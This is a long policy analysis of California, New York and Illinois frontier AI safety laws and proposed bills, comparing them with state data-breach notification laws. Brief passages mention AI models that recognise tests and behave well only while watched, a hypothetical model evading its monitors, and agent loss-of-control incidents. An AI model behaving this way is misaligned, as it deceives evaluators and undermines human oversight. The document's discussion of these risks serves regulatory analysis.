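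The events of 2026 offer some reassurance that a near miss can move a government to act before a disaster does. The Hugging Face attack became public, with no known deaths, and politicians reacted within months. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that by September, Newsom had ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047. But the next failure may be a disaster, and this reaction depended on companies choosing to disclose what had happened.

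Developers may also not know how their own models will behave. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such recognition had become more common. A developer could then honestly report a misleading result. Publishing the test method as well as the score helps, because outside researchers may find the flaw. Licensing has the same problem, since an office that relied on the same test would approve the same dangerous model and give the public more confidence in it.

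### The case for starting with disclosure

The best argument for the state laws is that nobody knows what the right rules are. The Reason Foundation observes that the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and prefers rules based on demonstrated risks. Ziosi et al., writing for Carnegie, argue that SB 53 can produce real-world evidence for later rules, including federal ones, and that acting too soon risks entrenching ineffective policies.

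xAI's decision to drop its own limit supports them. If California had copied that limit in 2025 and required every model to lie less than half the time on one benchmark, the state would now be enforcing a lenient number that xAI no longer uses. Companies would also have had a reason to train their models for that particular test. A mistaken technical rule can make companies less safe by diverting their effort, which is worse than wasting some staff time on a mistaken disclosure rule.

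This argument works against detailed technical requirements, but it is much weaker against conduct rules in general. A duty of reasonable care changes as good practice changes, which is why courts still use it. Disclosure laws also go out of date. In less than a year, incidents had occurred that SB 53's definition did not clearly cover.

The law also hasn't yet produced much of the promised evidence about risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) attributes much of what the public knows about the recent loss-of-control incidents to companies' voluntary reports. Cal OES's first annual report isn't due until January 2027. So far, SB 53 has mostly revealed its own gaps, because watchdogs and researchers could use the published frameworks to show how loosely companies could write them. Those findings are useful for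 drafting a better law, which California legislators have begun to do. The Carnegie writers, who defend the approach, also think more should follow SB 53.

### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, in California. The bill would expand SB 53 to regulate conduct as well as disclosure. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the bill text, it would also lower the compute threshold tenfold and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

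| | SB 53 today | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
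| Risk assessment before internal use and release | As the company's framework provides | Required |
| Independent oversight of large developers | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders from Cal OES, including orders to suspend a model |

The spending test would fix an odd result of the current law. The start-up in the earlier example, with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales, would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

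The bill would place "embedded" evaluators with large developers. The state would assign them, so unlike Illinois's auditors, they would not depend on the developer for their jobs. If they worked there year-round, they could also see a dangerous test result while there was still time to act on it. Federal inspectors have worked full-time at US nuclear plants under a similar arrangement since the late 1970s, but inspectors are known to sometimes grow too close to the people they see every day. California would also have to find enough qualified people, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

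Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. Suspension is the clearest example of what disclosure can't do. If Cal OES had held this power in the summer of 2026 and learned of the Hugging Face attack while it was under way, it could have ordered OpenAI to switch the agents off, whereas a report within 15 days could only have described what they did.

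It is less clear whether the orders could stop a reckless release before anything went wrong. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the government could shut models down "if the risks are too high", but her summary of the bill connects the orders to critical safety incidents. If an order can only follow such an incident, the developer with weak biological safeguards might still be able to release its model, even though its evaluators would have warned the state. An order would also do little about a model whose weights had already been copied elsewhere.

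An agency with the power to suspend models could do serious harm if it mistook a false alarm for a real threat and suspended a model that hospitals and banks rely on. The evaluators therefore matter as much as the power to issue orders, because an agency that can stop a model within hours needs equally fast advice on whether to do so.

### SB 27: reports and limits on computing

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more ambitious and concerns the speed of AI development. His announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, describes the bill's purpose as making sure that safety keeps pace with innovation. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify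 the figures.

These reports would resemble the Toxics Release Inventory more than anything in the existing laws does, because they would give the public a number it could compare between companies and from month to month. Developers would also be tempted to use the same accounting tricks. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its computing to serve customers, 37 percent for research and 3 percent for risk mitigation. If it relabels a tenth of its research as safety work, the safety share rises to 6.7 percent without any change in the work itself. Some relabelling would be defensible, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Verifiers would therefore find it easier to catch invented numbers than overly broad definitions of safety work.

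SB 27 would then let Cal OES act on what it learned. The office could limit the computing developers use for frontier research, require them to devote a minimum share to risk mitigation, and delay or limit their internal use of models that automate AI research. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that any such step would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options.

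These powers address the competition that Adler described. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. A limit on all developers removes much of that disadvantage, which disclosure cannot do. The limit on internal use also covers the period before release, when a self-improving model could do the most damage.

The details would be difficult. Mowshowitz describes the research limits as proportional, so a developer could raise its research allowance by adding chips for its customers. If the limit were 40 percent, a developer with a million chips could use 400,000 for research. Adding 500,000 chips for customers would raise that to 600,000. A proportional limit would therefore restrain a company with a fast-growing chatbot business less than a laboratory with few customers, even if their research was equally dangerous. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he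 would have opposed endorsing one like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

Bonta sponsors both bills along with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1. But the bills are only proposals, and the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. If they pass, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them. If they pass in 2027, they will take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make them urgent measures. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

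## Whether state laws can stand in for a federal law

The case for relying on state laws while Congress has none of its own comes down to five premises:

1. The risk from frontier AI justifies legal duties now.
2. Congress has not imposed them, and nobody can rely on it to do so soon.
3. One large state's duty has national effect, because a company develops a model once and anyone can read a published document.
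4. States can administer the duty.
5. What the country loses by comparison with a federal law is tolerable.

If all five are true, state laws can stand in for a federal law until Congress acts. The argument works well for documents developers publish, but much less well for reports they send to a state in confidence.

### The risk, and the inaction of Congress

The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode as saying that no American jurisdiction had previously said so clearly that catastrophic risk from AI "is worth taking seriously". Eight of California's members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which they called "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". California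 already had laws against deceptive AI in elections, nonconsensual deepfakes and employment discrimination, so it didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm.

The complaint that the risks are hypothetical is more serious, but it is weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047, because a cheaper duty needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the law pays for itself by cutting the annual probability of one by 0.01 percentage points. A legislator can therefore think the duty worthwhile without believing that catastrophe is likely, although it is uncertain whether disclosure reduces the risk even that much.

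*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as filling a gap left by Congress. In 2025 Congress mostly argued about whether to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on such laws, and an attempt to add a ten-year ban to a defence bill also failed.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that two House members later released a bipartisan discussion draft, in June 2026, with much the same core duties as the state laws. The White House also changed its tone after April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. But the executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Neither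 the draft nor the voluntary scheme imposes any duties, so the premise about Congress holds for now.

### How far one state's law reaches

Singer and Phillips-Robins write that California and the federal government are the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers, California because so many leading companies are based there. A company doesn't normally train a separate model for each state. If a developer adds a filter against biological misuse because its framework under California law promises one, the filter will usually protect people in Texas as well.

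Anyone in the country can read a published framework, so a second state law requiring the same document adds little beyond a backup in case California repeals its law or a court strikes it down.

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, allows but does not require Cal OES and the attorney general to share confidential incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The phrase "state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so officials in other states, such as Texas, have no clear way to get a report.

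The clause on sharing doesn't mention the summaries of internal risks, though another law might allow Cal OES to pass them on. If a summary disclosed that an unreleased model running in a Texas data centre had begun to evade its monitors, a few people in California would know, but emergency managers in Texas might not. New York and Illinois will receive their own reports from January 2027, but the other 47 states will still receive none.

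Residents of those states can benefit from reports they never see. If a summary prompts California's attorney general to investigate and the company fixes the problem, everyone benefits. But this requires officials who answer to Californians to spend their limited time on a danger that may lie in another state. California could help by requiring Cal OES to share serious reports with the federal government. A federal law could go further by sending every report to one office and requiring that office to warn any affected state.

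### What only Washington has

States can do the basic work of a disclosure law, which is to collect documents, compare them with what companies do, and sue. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Attorneys general from different states can also share the work of a large case. Staffing is a weakness, but Congress could underfund a federal office too.

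Judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough is harder, and the federal government has advantages in doing so that states can't copy. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign government is trying to steal a particular company's model weights. A state official reviewing that company's security plan can't judge it against a threat she doesn't know about. The federal government can give individual state officials security clearances, but it decides which classified information they see.

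The federal government also tests models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. A state could hire its own testers, but they would not have the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons.

States cannot impose export controls like the federal directive of 12 June 2026, which, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who aren't US citizens. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, so if the United States and China ever agree to limit dangerous training runs, the federal government will have to sign the agreement. A state law can at most give other governments an example to follow.

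CAISI already tests models and the president already controls exports, and both can continue without a federal disclosure law while the country relies on SB 53. But CAISI has no right to the summaries that developers send to Cal OES, nor does Cal OES have a right to CAISI's results. A federal statute could give each access to the other's information and make the testing compulsory.

How much the country loses without a federal law therefore depends on what that law would require. A federal copy of SB 53 would improve the sharing of confidential reports and change little else. A statute that required federal testing and let an agency block a release would do far more. CSIS points out that Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, that no authority could have compelled it to, and that another company might have chosen differently. State disclosure laws don't provide that authority. CSIS still considers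 them useful alongside federal testing, because a test before release examines a model at one moment, while disclosure duties continue for as long as the company uses the model.

The loss is tolerable if the wait for a federal law is short, since without the state laws there would be no duty in the meantime. It becomes harder to accept if the wait is long or if models soon become dangerous enough that somebody needs the power to stop one.

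### The democratic objection

California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's population. Other Americans had no vote for the legislators who wrote these laws and can't vote them out. This objection gets stronger as a state law's national effect grows, because a law that changes how a company treats its models everywhere also affects Texans, who can't repeal it.

Defenders of the laws can reply that states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, known as the police power, and don't lose it because a company also sells its product elsewhere. Any rule that a big state makes for a national company has some effect outside its borders, though courts limit such effects. This reply establishes at most that California may legislate, which leaves open whether Texans should be content with the result.

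A better answer is that Congress, which represents every state, can override these laws whenever it can agree on a bill. The Senate's 99–1 vote is some evidence that the rest of the country tolerates state action. But the vote came before Newsom signed SB 53, so it wasn't consent to that law. Congress also struggles to pass anything, so its failure to override these laws is weak evidence that it approves of them.

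Without state laws, developers would decide for themselves what to tell the public, and Texans have no vote in OpenAI's decisions either. A disclosure law takes almost nothing from Texans and gives their own legislators documents to work with. The objection is much stronger against rules on conduct. If California passes AB 1 and Cal OES suspends a model in an emergency, an office that Texans did not elect could cut off a tool that a Houston hospital relies on.

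California may have an incentive to regulate AI too strictly when the burden falls on people elsewhere, but it also has an incentive to regulate too weakly. It has many of the industry's jobs and much of its tax revenue, while a pandemic would kill people everywhere. Its legislators removed audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty, and all eight members of Congress who wrote against SB 1047 represented California. A voter in another state might reasonably complain that California's law is too weak.

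### How California's data-breach law spread

States have written rules for a national industry before. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone obtains their personal data without permission. The law took effect on 1 July 2003 and protected only California residents.

The first major test of California's breach notification law involved ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia that had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In early 2005 the company wrote to about 35,000 Californians. The security writer Bruce Schneier reports in *ChoicePoint* that the company said it would not notify anyone else because no law required it to. Within days it agreed to warn another 110,000 people across the country.

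Accounts differ on why ChoicePoint also notified people outside California. The Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005) gives the company's explanation that investigators had told it the fraud appeared to be national. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) credits pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states. Either way, California's law brought the breach to light but was not enough by itself to get letters to people in other states. The law also affected the count of victims. The ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* notes that the company reached its total of 145,000 by looking only at records the thieves had accessed since the law took effect.

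Other states then copied California. The sponsors of two bills in the Alaska Legislature cited ChoicePoint and based their text on California's law, though Alaska had no such law in force until 2009. Thirty-four states had passed data security laws by December 2006 (Stevens 2007, *Data Security*), and all 50 had breach notification laws by 2018. States also worked together on enforcement. The attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia reached a joint settlement with ChoicePoint that required it to screen its customers better (Washington State Attorney General's Office).

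Congress never passed a general law. It has required breach notices only in particular sectors, such as health care.

### What the laws did to identity theft

States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent.

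They used the identity thefts that people in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Dividing the eight years into half-years gave 16 periods for each of 50 states, or 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was:

log(reports) = β × law + state effect + period effect + controls

The variable "law" is 1 if the state had a notification law in that period and 0 if it didn't. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Nevada's high rate of identity theft and Iowa's low one. The period effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β is the change in reports associated with having a law after these adjustments.

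This comparison would be misleading if states had passed their laws because identity theft was rising, but Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft had not acted sooner. Chance played a large part in the timing. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator".

The estimate is not very precise. A prepublication version of the paper put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, and valued it at about $87 million a year. Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an early draft, with data only up to 2007, had found a reduction of just 2 percent. The paper's abstract describes the 6.1 percent as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the researchers measured identity theft of every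 kind. At most about 35 percent of known cases came from corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those cases, the reduction among them was at least 17 percent.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether breach notification laws worked. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Breach counts can hide a real improvement, because companies disclose more breaches once a law requires it. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no lasting fall in the misuse of stolen data. They suggest that inconsistent state standards may be partly to blame and that a federal law might do better. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), another empirical paper, calls the question "far from settled".

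*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) may explain some of the disagreement by separating the laws into their parts. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states with similar earlier records. The basic duty to notify victims reduced reports of identity theft by about 3 to 5 percent. A duty to also notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10 percent. Kesari isn't sure why the second duty had a larger effect, but companies may fear an investigation, or regulators may be better at reaching victims.

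If AI is similar, reports to a regulator may do more good than notices to the public. That would weaken the claim that one state's law is enough, because under SB 53 those reports are the part of the law that benefits other states least.

### Whether the states delayed Congress

State data breach notification laws may have made a federal law less likely by making the lack of one less of a problem. Once most states had passed such laws, most victims received letters. Companies managed to comply, often by sending one national notice with supplements for particular states, according to Insurance Journal's *State Laws Complicate Data Breach Notification Policy* (2014).

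Eventually, each side also stood to lose something from the other's bill. Target's chief financial officer told Congress that one standard was "easier to follow than 47", and retailers wanted a federal law that would override state laws. Some attorneys general feared losing their power to enforce. After the Equifax breach, consumer groups worried that a federal plan for credit freezes, which block new accounts in a victim's name, would displace stronger state protections.

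The success of state laws was probably not the main reason Congress failed to pass a federal law, at least at first. Only California had a notification law in force at the beginning of 2005, so state laws had had little chance to succeed. The ChoicePoint breach was national news that year, and Congress held at least four hearings on breaches and identity theft. It considered numerous bills over the next two years but passed none.

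The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security* (2008) describes more ordinary obstacles to a federal breach notification law. Several committees had competing bills. Some would have replaced state laws, some would have kept stronger state laws in force, and one approach would have replaced every state's notification law except California's. Business groups and privacy advocates took opposite sides on whether to replace state laws. In a later Congress, a Senate committee recommended a Data Breach Notification Act in *Senate Report 111-290*, but that bill didn't become law either.

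The state laws did give Congress a model. The Congressional Research Service found that the federal proposals largely followed them, but the proposals lacked the votes to pass. The same may now be happening with AI, where members of Congress have a tested model to copy and still disagree about preemption. A stopgap could therefore last twenty years, so it matters whether the state AI laws would be tolerable for that long.

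### Where the comparison fails

Kesari found the largest benefits of breach laws in provisions that helped victims protect themselves, and concluded that damage to a company's reputation was unlikely to be enough on its own. A person who learns that thieves have her Social Security number can freeze her credit, but she can do almost nothing to protect herself after reading that a model might help someone make a pathogen. AI disclosure therefore has to rely mostly on reputation and regulators, and may achieve less than even the modest results of breach laws.

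In other respects, AI is better suited to state regulation than data breaches are. Breach laws protect people according to where they live, so residents of Alabama had no state law protecting them until their legislature acted, 15 years after California's law took effect, but they can read an AI framework as soon as it is published. Breach laws also apply to almost every business that holds personal data, including small shops that can't afford a lawyer for each state. The AI laws put their heaviest duties on a handful of rich companies, for which complying with three sets of rules is a minor expense.

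The federal government has also been more hostile to state AI laws than it was to state breach laws. Congress debated replacing the breach laws as they spread, but no president set up a task force to challenge them in court, as President Trump did for state AI laws in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) nevertheless predicted that state AI disclosure laws would spread and converge. Illinois has since joined California and New York, and Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills.

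The biggest difference between data breaches and catastrophic AI risk may be how much time states have to improve their laws. A slow response to data breaches left many people with stolen identities, but legislators could learn from each year's breaches. This led to some of the states' most useful amendments, such as closing a loophole for companies that lost encrypted data together with the key. Learning this way requires many failures that a society can survive, and legislators passed the AI laws because they fear that the first failure could kill people on a large scale.

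## How far the three states' requirements agree

Three state laws can substitute for one national law only if a developer can obey all of them at once without much extra effort. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard. Both descriptions are roughly right, but how similar the laws are is a separate question from whether they function as a national standard.

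### What harmonisation means

Laws are harmonised on a subject if they require the same things of the same companies, so that the same conduct satisfies all of them. Harmonised laws often share their wording, but laws with the same wording can still be interpreted differently. All three states require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. If New York's regulator decided that every update counted and a California court decided that only major retraining did, a developer releasing a minor update would need a new report in New York but not in California.

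Under mutual recognition, states keep different rules but each accepts compliance with the others', as with driving licences. None of the three AI laws accepts compliance with another state's law, so a developer that has reported an incident to California must still report it to New York. A rival bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026 came closer to recognition. It would have let a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol meet one of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules for AI models.

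A company may also choose to follow the strictest rule everywhere, because running one compliance system is cheaper than running three. De facto national standards usually come about this way. But because the laws still differ, any company can go back to doing the minimum in each state.

Where laws differ, their duties may stack or conflict. Duties stack if a developer can meet them all by meeting the strictest one. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Duties conflict if obeying one state's law means breaking another's, as would happen if one state required developers to publish their audit reports in full and another made the same reports confidential. The three AI laws contain no such conflict.

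A drawback of stacking the requirements is that the strictest state in effect decides for the others. If two states require a document once a year and a third requires it every month, the company will write it every month. People who complain about a "patchwork" of state laws may therefore really be objecting to the strictest law.

### How New York rewrote its law

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the final law with the differently designed bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models that developers distilled from them. It applied to companies whose computing costs had exceeded $5 million for one such model and $100 million for all of them together. It required them to write a "safety and security protocol" describing their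 protections against critical harm, their testing and their cybersecurity, and naming the senior people responsible for compliance. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it with a second bill, called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.

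Davis Wright Tremaine reports that when Hochul signed the act in December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the ban on unreasonable risk, which left developers to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. It was less fair to the rest of the bill, since California's law is hardly more specific about what a good framework must contain.

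Legislators introduced the amendments in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amendments replaced the original article with one that uses California's terms, including its frontier AI framework, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. They also added the transparency report, which the June bill lacked, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. One change made the law broader by replacing the casualty threshold of 100 people with California's threshold of more than 50.

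An earlier version of the bill also protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed that section. According to MultiState, Bores explained that state labour law already covered most of the conduct it addressed.

Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". But to match California, New York dropped a rule on distillation that would have covered small models that imitate dangerous large ones. California's law probably doesn't cover these models, so the alignment probably reduced the number of models covered.

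New York also went beyond the California text. It kept its shorter reporting deadline, set higher penalties for repeat violations, and created an office that can write rules and register developers.

### What Illinois copied and added

Illinois took its definitions and most of its duties from California, and its 72-hour deadline and registration rule from New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) calls the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical. Illinois's main addition is the independent audit. It also requires developers to publish their summaries of catastrophic risk in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to check.

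Most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, the company will use the framework it wrote for California.

California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's act has no such clause, so New York City could in principle add its own rules.

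| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | What satisfies all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | California's date |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | Same as California | New York's level of detail |
| Format of published risk summaries | Any | Any | Machine-readable | A machine-readable version |
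| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office accepts | Quarterly, or on a schedule agreed with the agency | Quarterly summaries to each state |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | A report to each state within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Two separate filings |
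| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | The Illinois audit |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes | California's rules, plus protection for reports to the Illinois agency |
| Regulator's power to add reporting duties | None | Yes | No general power | Depends on New York's future rules |
| Duties a federal standard can replace | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, frameworks and audits | A standard that meets Illinois's conditions |

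### One framework for three states

A single framework document can satisfy all three laws. The statutes list the same ten subjects in the same order, and each requires developers to review the framework yearly and publish material changes within 30 days. A developer could take the framework it already publishes for California, make sure it is detailed enough for New York, and post it once on its website.

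The required level of detail is the most likely source of trouble. Gluck thinks the difference between "approaches" and "handles" may have no practical effect, although "handles" may suggest slightly more strongly that the developer must have put its policy into practice. New York's words "in detail" could matter more. OpenAI's framework promises to tailor some safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate". In California, that can count as a description of the company's approach, if a vague one. New York's office could decide that it isn't detailed enough, and could issue a rule that explains what is.

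OpenAI would then have little reason to keep a vaguer framework for California, because it would have to comply with both documents and critics would compare them line by line. A strict reading in New York would probably improve the framework that everyone reads, and California's attorney general could enforce any promises OpenAI added to satisfy New York.

From 2028, a developer that uses one framework for all three states could violate three laws at once by breaking it. The maximum penalties would total $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. If the developer persuaded one state's attorney general not to sue, the other two still could.

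One transparency report can serve all three states. The Illinois act doesn't define "machine-readable", so the safest course is to attach a structured data file to the usual system card. For incidents and internal risks, a developer can write one text but has to send it to each state separately.

### Registration and ownership disclosure

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of a new office, DIGIT. The office had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

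The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts, and certain owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, and many public companies have no such owner. Suppose an investment fund bought 8 percent of a private developer in 2023 and sold its stake in 2025. The developer would have to name the fund when it registered in 2027. If the developer went public in 2028, it would have to file a new statement, which might not name any owners.

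The registration rule resembles a licence because operating without a current statement is illegal. But the act, as the New York State Senate published it, gives the office no power to reject a complete statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The act also leaves unclear whether the lists of owners will be public.

New York requires developers to file a statement, pay a fee and renew the statement every two years. The Illinois General Assembly copied this rule almost word for word, but statements there expire after one year. California has no such rule. A developer subject to both the New York and Illinois rules therefore has to make two filings with nearly the same information, pay two fees and track two renewal dates. For a company with at least $500 million in revenue, this is little more than a nuisance.

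### How a federal standard can replace a state duty

An interoperability provision lets a developer meet a state duty by complying with a federal standard. Each of the three laws has one, and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the same basic steps in all of them:

1. The state recognises a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to its own, or stricter.
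2. A developer declares to the state that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state rule.
3. The developer then counts as complying with the state rule as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to, it has violated state law.

The third step can turn federal advice into a binding duty. Suppose the federal testing centre, CAISI, published voluntary guidance for developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours, and Cal OES recognised it. A developer that chose to follow the guidance and then took four days to report an incident would face no federal penalty. But it would have broken California law and could owe up to $1 million, even though four days is well within the state's ordinary deadline.

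A developer might accept that risk to avoid writing several reports about the same event. California could then lose information, because under AGORA's copy of SB 53, a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to the state. New York avoids this problem by requiring a developer that follows a federal standard to send the state's office a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.

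Each state also compares the federal standard with its own law. A federal deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's but looser than New York's, so developers could use it to comply with California's law but not New York's.

In California and New York, a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois it can also replace the duties on frameworks and audits, but it must meet a stricter test. It must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require independent audits and incident reports. The hypothetical CAISI guidance would fail this test, so a developer that followed it would still owe Illinois a separate report within 72 hours. The Illinois agency "shall" designate a federal standard, whereas the regulators in the other two states "may", but this difference has little effect until a standard qualifies.

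No state is known to have recognised a federal standard for incident reporting. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described recognition as something yet to happen, and the provisions in New York and Illinois take effect only in January 2027. There is also very little to recognise, because the federal scheme for early access to models is voluntary and covers testing before release, not incident reporting.

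### Whether the agreement will last

Legislators have good reasons to copy a law that has already passed. MeriTalk reported that the Illinois bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, which suggests that the shared text can attract support from both parties. According to CSIS, such laws are similar partly because many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups took part in each negotiation and leading state legislators coordinated their work. The bills that became law were close to what companies already did, and stricter ones failed. OpenAI has endorsed the spread of matching state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism".

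Massachusetts bill S. 2630 uses the same thresholds and 15-day deadline as California and leaves outside evaluation optional, so it would add little for developers except another office to deal with.

Michigan's HB 4668 looks more like New York's June 2025 bill. It would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous year. A company with many small, cheap models could therefore have duties in Michigan and none in the other states. The bill would require independent audits but would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. These duties would still add to the existing ones.

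In June 2026, CSIS described both bills as at an early stage and considered Michigan's far from approval. Both legislatures end their two-year sessions around the turn of the year, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The three enacted laws may diverge before other states pass similar ones. New York's office can consider new reporting duties without going back to the legislature. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (September 2026) reported that Hochul had said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". California's SB 1047 would have required one, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. California's December 2026 bills would lower the compute threshold and add emergency orders, among other changes.

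Copying has also made mistakes harder to correct. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which did not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. If California improves its definition in 2027, the other two states will keep the old one until their own legislatures act. The laws would then be less uniform because one of them had improved, so uniformity alone is a poor measure of how well the states are doing.

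A model act could help states change their laws together. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts statutes for every state to enact in the same words. It helped write the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales and other business transactions across most of the country. But each legislature has to pass each update. The commission approved amendments to the code on emerging technologies in 2022, and New York didn't enact them until 2025. A three-year delay is tolerable in commercial law but would be very long for rules about frontier AI.

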